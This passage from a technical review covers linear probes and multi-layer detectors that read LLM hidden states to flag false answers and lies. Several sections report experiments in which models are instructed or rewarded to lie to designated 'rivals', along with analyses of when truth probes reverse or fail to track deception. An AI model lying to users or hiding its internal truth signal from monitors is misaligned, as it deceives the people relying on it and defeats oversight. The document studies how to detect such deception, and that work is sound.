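Background documents in the prompt have a similar effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) used statements that came with a relevant passage, such as a fact-check, a film synopsis or the text of a bill. They instructed the model to support each statement once and refute it once, then subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response. They computed this "truth vector" with and without the passage and measured the angle between the two versions, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

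The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, fell sharply to a minimum in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the fall began around layer 9 and ended near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it began at layers 14 to 16 and ended at layers 20 to 25. In three of the models, the angle rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training and also for political fact-checks.

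In the first phase, the two truth vectors may be nearly perpendicular only because they are mostly noise. Adarsh and colleagues found that probes were usually inaccurate in early layers, and two vectors that are mostly noise will also be nearly perpendicular. The small angle in the middle phase is ambiguous too. For any one statement, the true response is always the one that supports it or always the one that refutes it, so the truth vector also contains the model's representation of the instruction. The angle may be small partly because the model represents the instruction the same way with and without the passage.

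### The direction under instructed lying

The largest change appears when the model has to say something it represents as false. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie, keeping only the trials in which the model did as instructed. For each condition, they took the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements at each layer, then computed the cosine between the honest and lying directions.

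In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite by the later layers. Linear classifiers could still separate true from false statements accurately within each condition. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when they gave it a role, such as a salesperson on commission, that led it to make false claims without being told to lie.

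Yang and colleagues call this a rotation, and they also found it in a task unrelated to truth. When the model had to identify whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, the left–right direction rotated too. The effect may therefore arise whenever a model converts an intermediate result into a different answer.

As a control, Yang and colleagues tested ordinary errors, using questions that the model got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts. True and false were less clearly separated for these questions than for instructed lies, and in later layers the hidden states formed curves, so a single truth direction was no longer well defined. Most wrong answers in medicine are presumably ordinary errors rather than instructed lies, so the rotation does not show how to detect them.

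Two fixed directions could also produce the appearance of a rotation. Suppose that a hidden state represents the truth of the statement along one direction, u, with strength a, and the answer the model is about to give along a perpendicular direction, v, with strength b. For an honest model, truth and answer agree, so true and false statements differ along a·u + b·v. For a lying model, they disagree, and the difference lies along a·u − b·v. With u and v of length 1, the cosine between the two is

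(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

In early layers, where the model has not yet worked out an answer, b is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 when b equals a, and to −0.8 when b is three times a. The directions u and v stay the same throughout, and the truth can still be read along u. The measured cosines are consistent with both this account and a real rotation, but a probe trained on honest and dishonest examples together could help tell them apart. If the truth has its own direction, the probe should find it in the late layers.

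### When a failing probe does not mean lost information

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran an experiment of this kind. In each trial, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe reads the hidden state just before the reply and predicts the secret value. The model replies with a letter, and every trial assigns new letters to the two values so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter the model will output.

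Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials only and another on both kinds. On ally trials, the secret value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained to predict the truth therefore gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer, and ends up with the same weights. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any probe trained on allies,

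AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This equation holds whatever the model does. The experiment measured which of the two the probe follows on rival trials, which the equation does not determine. The table gives the AUROC for the truth at the final layer, on about 150 rival trials held out from both probes.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
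|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

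The last column shows that the lying models still represented the truth in a form that a linear probe could read, although the third column alone might suggest that they had stopped representing it or had learned to hide it. The models in the last two rows had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, but their ally-trained probes still tracked the truth.

The results of the probe trained on allies depended heavily on the layer. In the lying models whose full depth curves Jayabahu plotted, it separated true from false perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. In the rewarded Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer. This fits the account with two fixed directions, in which an ally-trained probe points along a·u + b·v and reverses once b exceeds a. After the reversal, its cosine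 with a pure truth probe, a/√(a² + b²), must be below 0.71. Jayabahu measured cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 between the two probes at the final layer of four rewarded models, although sampling noise also lowers measured cosines.

The comparison has two main weaknesses. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including rivals. More importantly, the prompt states the secret value, and the probe may just be reading a copy carried forward in the residual stream. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model must work out the value by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to lie, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was not reading a copied token. Two runs on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.87 and 0.96. None of the models lied reliably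 in this harder version, so the most striking result has been shown only when the prompt states the value.

Retraining a probe for every condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction for the same Llama model, trained a probe on ally trials from one of them, and tested it unchanged on the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while probes retrained for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one version, both the fixed and the retrained probe classified every ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080. A fixed probe isn't always safer, though. One that Jayabahu trained on the stated value fell to 0.282 when the model had to work the value out.

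Honest models can create the same ambiguity. Some medical tests give a model an answer and ask whether it is correct. If the model judges nearly all the training items correctly, its verdicts nearly always match the truth, and a late-layer probe may learn the verdict instead. The verdict and the truth differ only when the model is mistaken, and those are the cases a detector has to catch, so its training set needs enough items that the model misjudges. An earlier study by Mallen and colleagues, which Jayabahu cites, suggests that layer choice matters here as well, because their middle-layer probes usually followed the correct answer even when the model's output did not.

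### How a single layer can produce a truth direction

A single layer can create a truth signal, as Ravfogel and colleagues show with a toy transformer that has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Either both attributes are correct or both are random, so a model that detects whether the first pair is true can adjust its confidence when predicting the last token.

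During training, the attention layer learns two opposing operations. For a subject, it subtracts the subject's own vector and adds the vector of the correct attribute. For an attribute, it subtracts the attribute's own vector and adds the vector of the matching subject. Given "France, Paris", the layer adds and subtracts the vectors for both France and Paris, so they cancel. Given "France, Rome", it subtracts France and Rome but adds Paris and Italy, so all four vectors remain.

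After this step, false pairs have longer vectors than true ones, but no linear probe can separate them because the true pairs lie near the centre and the false ones surround them in all directions. Normalisation makes them separable by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose all sequences share a common component of length 1, and each of the four leftover pieces in a false pair also has length 1. A true pair's vector then has length 1, so rescaling leaves its common component at 1. A false pair's vector has length √5, so rescaling shrinks its common component to about 0.45. Any threshold between these two values separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for a model with this structure, a linear separator exists with normalisation but not without it. When they trained all the parameters of a similar one-layer model, a linear probe also worked only after normalisation.

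Models with two and three layers learned different methods depending on the random starting point of training, even with the same architecture and task. In some runs, the model computed the truth of the first pair at the first attribute and then copied the result to the next token. In others, it used the one-layer method and computed the result directly at the later token. If larger models behave similarly, we should not expect the best layer in one model to be the best in another, even when both were trained on similar text.

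The toy model is a proof of concept for one possible mechanism. It covers only one kind of fact, its false statements are made by random substitution, and it treats the most frequent attribute as the true one. Ravfogel and colleagues do not suggest that large models necessarily work this way.

### Reading the changes between layers

If the signal changes with depth, a classifier could use how a hidden state changes across layers as well as its value at one layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) argues for reading the change each layer makes to the hidden state instead of the hidden state itself. It argues that a hidden state contains a lot of information that persists from layer to layer, such as the topic and the exact words, which a probe can pick up instead of truthfulness.

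They first tried simple summaries of the path, including the size of each update and how sharply the path turned. The size of the updates gave some information about whether an answer was right, but no summary worked consistently across datasets. They then trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in order, on the updates from every layer and every token. The LSTM evaluated answers supplied for each question, including the correct one.

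Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM and a linear probe at the middle layer on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM was more accurate on average for all eight training sets, by margins ranging from under 1 percentage point to nearly 12. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows average accuracy on the eight datasets not used for training, for classifiers trained on two sets of school science questions.

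| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Updates at the middle layer, all tokens, LSTM | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Updates at all layers, last token, LSTM | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Updates at all layers, all tokens, LSTM | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| The same updates with their order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Hidden states at all layers, all tokens, LSTM | 83.6% | 76.6% |

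With only the middle layer, the LSTM did no better than the linear probe (second row), which suggests that its greater flexibility does not explain the gain. Reading all layers at the last token added 3 to 5 points. This supports reading many layers, but because the baseline is a fixed middle layer, some of the gain may come from access to a better layer rather than from combining several.

The last row weakens the argument for using updates. Plain hidden states did slightly better with one training set and clearly better with the other. Updates did better only with a third training set, OpenBookQA, by 76.8% to 69.9%. Damirchi and colleagues attribute this to the factual passages in that dataset's prompts, which a classifier trained on hidden states can overfit.

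Reading updates instead of hidden states makes no consistent difference because the updates contain no information that the hidden states lack. Since h(m) equals h(0) plus all the updates before layer m, any weighted sum of the hidden states can be rewritten as a weighted sum of h(0) and the updates. Reading updates can therefore only make a pattern easier or harder to learn from limited data, depending on how misleading the material that persists across layers is.

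Yang and colleagues also used trajectories, in their case to detect lies. They projected each hidden state onto three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instructions, and successful versus failed lies. They then trained a linear classifier on the values from all layers. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 77% on instruction wordings it had not seen. In role-play scenarios, a classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie scored 68%, compared with 82% for one trained on those scenarios.

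### Whether the model uses the signal

None of these readings shows that the truth direction affects the model's output. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments gave early evidence that hidden states at the end of a statement affect whether the model labels it true or false. But patching replaces the entire hidden state, so it shows where relevant information passes but not which direction carries it.

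Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, is more specific. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B. The model's probability for a correct answer was about 4.5 times lower when two false sentences preceded the question instead of two true ones. At layer 11, where their probe was most accurate, they added three times the difference between the average true and false hidden states. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their truth vectors reliably flipped the models' outputs.

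A successful steering experiment does not establish that the model normally relies on the direction, because a large enough push can change an output by a route that the model rarely uses. The direction that reads truth best may also steer worst. In the Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu instructed to lie, adding the mixed probe's direction at layer 32 of 42 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, in trials where the secret value was 1. The direction of the ally-trained probe moved it between 16% and 93%. In the model rewarded for lying, the mixed direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. A plausible reason is that by layer 32 the model has already turned the secret value into an answer. Pushing on the answer then has an effect, and pushing on the truth comes too late. (Even the larger effect may be a simple bias towards answering "1", since the same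 push went into every trial.)

Head-patching experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that this conversion happens in the middle layers. In the honest run, they replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. Most heads had almost no effect. A handful in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the model's answer and also rotated the truth direction, while equal numbers of randomly chosen heads did neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not as proof that the rotation causes the lie.

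Removing a direction is a stricter test of whether the model needs it, and the results so far are mostly negative. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people of that time believed, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and the truth probe readings moved towards "true" along with the answers. If the answers depended on the truth directions, removing those directions should have largely undone the effect, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the behaviour but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

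The steering and removal results are compatible because a model that responds to strong steering along the truth direction may still have other copies of the signal or other ways to reach the same answer. Removing the direction at each layer separately, and then at all layers at once, would test whether copies in different layers explain the results. If the answers changed only when the direction was removed at all layers, the model would be using a signal that several layers can supply. If they changed in neither case, as Ghosh's small effects would suggest, the probes would be detecting a by-product of the computation. Such a by-product can still reveal errors, but in the persona experiment it moved towards "true" for exactly the false statements that the model went on to endorse.

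## One layer against many: comparison experiments

To find out whether reading several layers catches more errors than reading one, researchers compare a combined score with a single layer's score on the same examples. The result depends heavily on which single layer they choose. The oracle layer, meaning the one that scores best on the test examples, is the hardest to beat. But a user has to pick a layer before seeing those results, either by a fixed rule, such as taking the middle one, or by comparing layers on training data.

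### Averaging the best five layers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, introduced LayerMix, which averages the probes from a model's five best layers:

1. Score every layer by five-fold cross-validation. This means splitting the training data into five parts, training a logistic regression probe on four of them, measuring its AUROC on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test.
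2. Keep the five layers with the highest average AUROC.
3. Retrain a probe on each of these layers with all the training data, and average the five probabilities.

For an example x, the final score is

p(x) = (1/5) Σ f(l)(h(l)),

where the sum runs over the five selected layers, h(l) is the hidden state of the last token after layer l, and f(l) is that layer's probe. Since the method chooses layers from training data alone, a user could apply it without knowing the oracle layer.

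Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the answers came from three datasets: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and the FaithDial conversations (5,848). On TruthfulQA, the best single layers were 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. On the other two datasets, the best layer was one or two layers earlier for Llama and Mistral, and still 18 for Qwen. The five selected layers were usually consecutive, such as layers 17 to 21 for Qwen on TruthfulQA.

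The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Layers read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five (LayerMix) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Layer at 75% depth | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
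| Layer at 25% depth | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

LayerMix's AUROC is only 0.002 higher than the oracle layer's, but 0.013 higher than the middle layer's and 0.036 higher than the last layer's. The last layer puts 8.2% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the oracle layer and 4.6% for LayerMix. Lee and colleagues estimate that LayerMix would raise 15–20% fewer false alarms than the middle layer if the cut-off were set to catch 90% of wrong answers.

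Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, though its AUROC was never more than 0.008 higher. Averaging the best three, seven or ten layers made little difference to the mean AUROC, which stayed between 0.952 and 0.953.

Lee and colleagues do not test a single layer chosen by the same cross-validation, which is what a careful user with enough labels would use. They label the one-layer version of their method "oracle" and give it the oracle layer's scores, so their results do not show how much lower the scores would be if the layer were chosen without the test data. With thousands of labels, the difference is probably small. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, all five selected layers had a cross-validated AUROC above 0.93, and the oracle layer had 0.943. With few labels, the choice of layer would be less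 reliable, and averaging across layers might help more.

Lee and colleagues take the gain from averaging as evidence that layers complement each other. But each probe has some error from fitting thousands of weights to a limited sample, and averaging can cancel part of this error even when every layer holds the same signal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could average five probes from one layer, each trained on a different resample of the data, and compare the result with LayerMix.

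How a detector combines layers also matters. Lee and colleagues joined the hidden states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth into one vector and trained a single probe on it. Its AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.941 for a probe on the middle layer alone. The joined vector contains all the information in the middle layer's hidden state, so the lower AUROC must come from fitting three times as many weights to the same labels. CLAP, a neural network that learns how much attention to give each layer, reached 0.928 on the same data.

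Regularisation had a larger effect than averaging. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening it a thousandfold from a common default raised the oracle layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. LayerMix, with the same strong regularisation, scored 0.960. Default regularisation was also too weak in *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of probes that read one model's text through another model's hidden states. With 15,090 training examples, probes on the full hidden state had an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on their training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data, and stronger regularisation recovered the loss. If an experiment tunes its multi-layer detector more carefully than its single-layer one, the effect of regularisation could therefore look like a benefit of reading more layers.

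### Averaging every layer

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, averaged all layers instead of selecting a few. Their detector reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. At each layer it uses the output of one attention head rather than the full hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. HalluTracer trains a logistic regression probe for every head and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the training data. It does this on three random resamples of the training data and averages the results to get the layer's score, L(l). The final score is the depth mean,

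(1/m) Σ L(l),

where m is the number of layers. The scores are log-odds, the weighted sums that logistic regression produces before it converts them to probabilities. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed AUROC by at most 0.72 points, where a point is 0.01.

Guo and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In HaluEval2, HELM and TrueFalse (Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple factual sentences), the prompt contains a statement from the dataset and the probe predicts whether it is true. In TruthfulQA, the probe instead assesses the models' own answers, which GPT-5.4 judged for factual errors. Lee and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but with supplied answers, so the AUROCs from the two studies are not comparable.

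For the single-layer comparison, Guo and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best separated true from false statements in the training data. They ran the comparison only on the three benchmarks with supplied statements, using six models, for 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The depth mean did better in all 18, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

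| Benchmark | Layer chosen on training data | Depth mean | Gain in points, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 1.22–2.24 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.55–1.03 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 3.16–5.15 |

The average gain is 2.2 points, about ten times LayerMix's gain over the oracle layer. An unstable choice of layer cannot fully explain this gain, because in four of the 18 combinations every split of the data led to the same layer, and the depth mean still gained between 0.59 and 3.16 points. Averaging over resamples cannot fully explain it either, because each single-layer score was already an average over three resamples.

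The choice of layer may still have been poor, because Guo and colleagues ranked the layers on the same data they used to train the probes, which can favour layers whose probes overfit. They did not report the oracle layer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from combining layers and how much from avoiding a bad choice.

The gain was probably also large because each probe used only one attention head. A head's 128 numbers may lack information that is present elsewhere in the same layer, and averaging over layers could recover some of it. A control experiment supports this explanation. When Guo and colleagues replaced single heads with full hidden states, still averaging over all layers, AUROC changed by at most 0.5 points on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse but rose by 1.8 to 2.3 points on HELM, where averaging over layers had helped most. If single heads lack more information on HELM, a single-layer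 probe on the full hidden state should come closer to the depth mean there, but they did not test one.

When the detector averages across layers, the choice of head matters little. In a version that averaged probabilities, picking a random head in each layer instead of the best one lowered the score by at most 0.7 points, and using the best five raised it by at most 0.1 points.

Guo and colleagues also compared different sets of layers in nine combinations of model and benchmark: two, four or eight evenly spaced layers, the first half of the network, the second half, and all layers. In all nine, AUROC rose from two layers to eight, and using all layers matched or beat using eight. Part of this rise comes from the spacing, because the two-layer set used the first and last layers, which are usually poor places to read the signal, and the larger sets added middle layers. The comparison with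 the two halves is stronger evidence, because each half contains many layers. Using all layers beat using either half in every case, so each half added something to the other.

HalluTracer had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.81 on the models' own TruthfulQA answers, and it did better than five other detectors for five of the six models. SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine information from many layers, had the highest AUROC for the sixth model and came second for the rest. This suggests that reading many layers also helps with generated answers, but the detectors differ in other ways too, and Guo and colleagues did not include a detector that reads one selected layer in this comparison. HalluTracer and SIVR-PD were also mostly less than two points apart, while HalluTracer's own AUROC typically varied by one to four points between splits of the data.

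### Combinations tested on the models' own answers

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison on generated answers. Its probe reads an early, a middle and a late layer, combines them with a small transformer, and predicts whether the model can answer a question correctly. Luan, Li and colleagues also trained the probe on reworded questions and on hidden states with added noise, and penalised it if its confidence did not fall as these disturbances grew.

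They measured performance with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common the target class is, so its values are not comparable with the AUROCs above. On TriviaQA, Luan and colleagues report that the three-layer probe beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 points across four models. A separate test, in which they reduced the full method to one layer, gave somewhat different figures:

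| Model | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 60.5 | 65.5 |

These gains over a strong single layer are much larger than LayerMix's. One possible reason is that Luan and colleagues combined distant layers rather than neighbouring ones, and distant layers can differ more. But they also used a flexible neural network to combine the layers, and they describe only a training and a validation set. If they made design choices on the validation set, the results would favour the full method. Small differences also call for caution, because removing the two-stage training procedure raised Qwen's score by 1.1 points.

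Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, combined different kinds of signal in a detector called BEATRICE. It reads hidden states from only one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, layer 17, which they chose on validation data. It also uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, the model's attention patterns, and, for each update to the residual stream, the size of the update and how far it pushed the model towards the token the model chose. The attention patterns and update measurements cover every layer, but only as summaries.

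Liu and colleagues trained the combined method on questions that require several facts, then tested it on similar questions and on PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Compared with hidden states alone, the combination raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.007 on the similar questions and PopQA, and by a statistically significant 0.015 to 0.020 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

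When the prompt contained no passage, the other signals on their own scored 0.832 on familiar questions, almost the same as hidden states alone (0.834). On Natural Questions, they scored 0.754, compared with 0.795 for hidden states. Summaries from every layer therefore could not replace one well-chosen hidden state on new material, though adding them to it improved results.

Liu and colleagues also report that the weaker signals corrected a third to a half of the hidden-state detector's mistakes. This isn't strong evidence that the signals complement each other, because random guessing would correct half of them. The researchers set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged as many answers as were wrong, which made the number of missed errors equal to the number of false alarms. A random detector that flags a share p of all answers would catch a share p of the missed errors and clear a share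 1 − p of the false alarms. Since the two groups are the same size, it would correct half of the mistakes overall. The gain in AUROC is better evidence, because it shows that the combined detector can identify when the weaker signals are reliable.

Researchers have also used probes from several layers to detect deception, where a model states something it represents as false. Guo and colleagues cite two examples from 2026. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged probe probabilities over selected layers, while Nordby, Pais and Parrack used a learned combination of selected probes. Guo and colleagues say the second study's results are consistent with their own finding that several layers work better than one. Combining layers may be unusually helpful for detecting deception, because a probe trained on honest answers can work at one depth and give reversed results at another. Gains in detecting deception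 are therefore weak evidence that combining layers helps detect ordinary mistakes.

### All layers or a selected band?

Guo and colleagues got their best results from all layers, while Lee and colleagues did better with five. In an earlier study, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), adding up scores from all layers made detection significantly worse than using the best layer. *HaloScope* learns from a model's unlabelled answers. It finds the main directions along which the hidden states of these answers vary, scores each answer by how far it extends along them, and uses the scores as rough labels to train a classifier. The paper attributes the worse result from combining layers to the top and bottom layers, which separate truthful from hallucinated answers poorly.

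The two newer results conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues did not test a band of the strongest layers, and an average over all layers can beat both halves of the network and still lose to the best five. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the gap between averaging all layers and LayerMix came from TruthfulQA, where averaging scored 0.026 lower. It scored 0.005 lower on HaluEval and 0.001 higher on FaithDial, where it also beat the oracle layer by 0.004.

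The most plausible explanation is that the weakest layers perform much worse on some datasets than on others. The layer at 25% depth had an AUROC of 0.855 on TruthfulQA, but 0.941 on HaluEval and 0.934 on FaithDial. Including early layers does little harm and may help when they are nearly as good as the best ones, but it dilutes the average when they are much worse. This is an inference from Lee and colleagues' results, but it agrees with the explanation in *HaloScope*.

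Guo and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. They measured how much the gap between the average scores of true and false statements changed from the first layer to the last. On HELM, the linear trend in this gap was only 10–20% of the average gap, so the signal was almost equally strong at every depth. The trend was 50–95% of the average gap on HaluEval2 and 109–198% on TrueFalse. Averaging over all layers helped most on HELM and least on TrueFalse.

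Part of that difference arises because AUROCs on TrueFalse were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. Pooled SNR, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within them, has no such ceiling. The depth mean's pooled SNR was higher than the selected layer's by an average of 20% on HELM, 9% on HaluEval2 and 7% on TrueFalse. The gains follow the same order as those in AUROC, but three benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

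The type of score probably matters as well. A well-regularised logistic probe that finds little signal gives every example nearly the same log-odds, so it barely affects how the average ranks them. Strong layers therefore get more influence without anyone setting weights. The scale of HaloScope's unsupervised scores, however, depends on the size of the activations, not on how well the layer separates right from wrong answers, so a layer with large activations and little relevant signal could dominate the sum.

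Guo and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same spread, which gives weak layers as much influence as strong ones. On TrueFalse, where the layers differ most, AUROC fell in all six models, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. On HELM it rose or fell by less than 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities, while Guo and colleagues averaged log-odds. This difference is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, because switching from log-odds to probabilities changed AUROC by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark.

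Overfitting is a weaker explanation. An overfitted probe can give confident scores even when its layer holds little signal, which would add noise to an average over all layers. Lee and colleagues' probes took about 4,000 numbers as input and had only about 3,300 training examples on TruthfulQA, while Guo and colleagues' probes took 128 numbers and had at least 2,400 examples. But FaithDial had only about 4,700 training examples, and averaging all layers did no harm there. Lee and colleagues also used strong regularisation, which should limit overfitting.

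Neither approach is safe when some layers give misleading scores on new material, as Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes did on negated sentences. Choosing a band by cross-validation on plain sentences would not exclude those layers, because they score very well on the training data.

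## Why averaging layers helps: the statistics

Averaging scores over many layers can work better than using the best single layer, even if all the layers carry the same signal, because averaging cancels noise. How much noise it cancels depends mainly on how correlated the layers' scores are.

### Layers of equal quality

We assume that m layers have equally good scores. In each layer, wrong answers score higher than right ones by an average of δ, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, so each layer's pooled SNR is d = δ/σ. We also assume that the scores of any two layers have a correlation of r within each group. If r is 1, an answer that scores unusually high in one layer scores equally high in all the others.

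Averaging leaves the gap at δ but reduces the spread. The variance of the average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

SNR of the mean = d √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)).

For normally distributed scores, AUROC is again Φ(SNR/√2). The table applies both formulas to 32 layers with an SNR of 1.4 each, so each layer alone has an AUROC of 0.839.

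| Correlation between layers | SNR of the mean | AUROC of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.839 |
| 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.916 |
| 0 | 7.92 | above 0.999 |

The fraction under the square root is the number of independent layers that would do equally well. At a correlation of 0.8, 32 layers are equivalent to 1.24 independent ones, and no number of layers can be equivalent to more than 1/r, or 1.25. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes the same effect for information sources in general, where a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The first few layers bring most of the gain. Averaging two layers raises the AUROC to 0.852 and averaging five raises it to 0.860, while the limit for infinitely many is 0.866. This may be why LayerMix performed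 almost equally well with three, five, seven or ten layers.

The formula also shows that LayerMix's advantage over the oracle layer proves little. Raising AUROC from 0.952 to 0.954 takes only about a 1.2% increase in SNR. Averaging five equally good layers would produce that increase even if the correlation between them were 0.97. If the other four layers were weaker than the oracle layer, the correlation would have to be somewhat lower.

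A gain from averaging does not prove that the layers hold different information. If every layer held the same estimate of whether an answer is right, plus its own random noise, the probes would make different mistakes and averaging would still help.

Layers that encode different information could produce the same correlation. If one layer's probe consistently misclassified answers about drug doses and another's consistently misclassified answers about diagnoses, their scores would also be imperfectly correlated, and averaging would help. To distinguish this from random noise, researchers would have to check whether layers disagree more often on particular kinds of question.

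### Layers of unequal quality

Real layers differ in quality, and neighbouring layers are usually more alike than distant ones. The formula still holds if r is the average correlation over all pairs of layers and d is the average SNR, as long as every layer's scores have the same spread. It then gives the depth mean's gain over the average layer. The depth mean beats the best layer only if that layer's SNR is less than √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)) times the average. With 32 layers, this factor is 1.39 at a correlation of 0.5 but only 1.11 at 0.8.

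Guo and colleagues report how much of the variation in HalluTracer's scores is common to all layers. Their figures imply average correlations between layers of roughly 0.37 to 0.64 across six models and three benchmarks, well below the 0.8 in the example above. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the gain the formula predicts over a typical layer with the gain they measured over the layer chosen on training data.

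| Benchmark | Implied correlation | Predicted SNR gain over a typical layer | Measured SNR gain over the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.58 | 30% | 16% |
| HaluEval2 | 0.59 | 29% | 6% |
| TrueFalse | 0.48 | 42% | 7% |

The predictions are approximate because they treat all variation that the layers do not share as independent noise. But they suggest why averaging helped AUROC least on TrueFalse, even though its layers are the least correlated. The chosen layer on TrueFalse was about a third better than a typical one, compared with about an eighth on HELM, so the average had to improve more on a typical layer to match the chosen one.

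The mixed results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with the same condition. Their average over all layers did worse than the oracle layer on TruthfulQA, where the early layers were weak, but it did not do worse on FaithDial.

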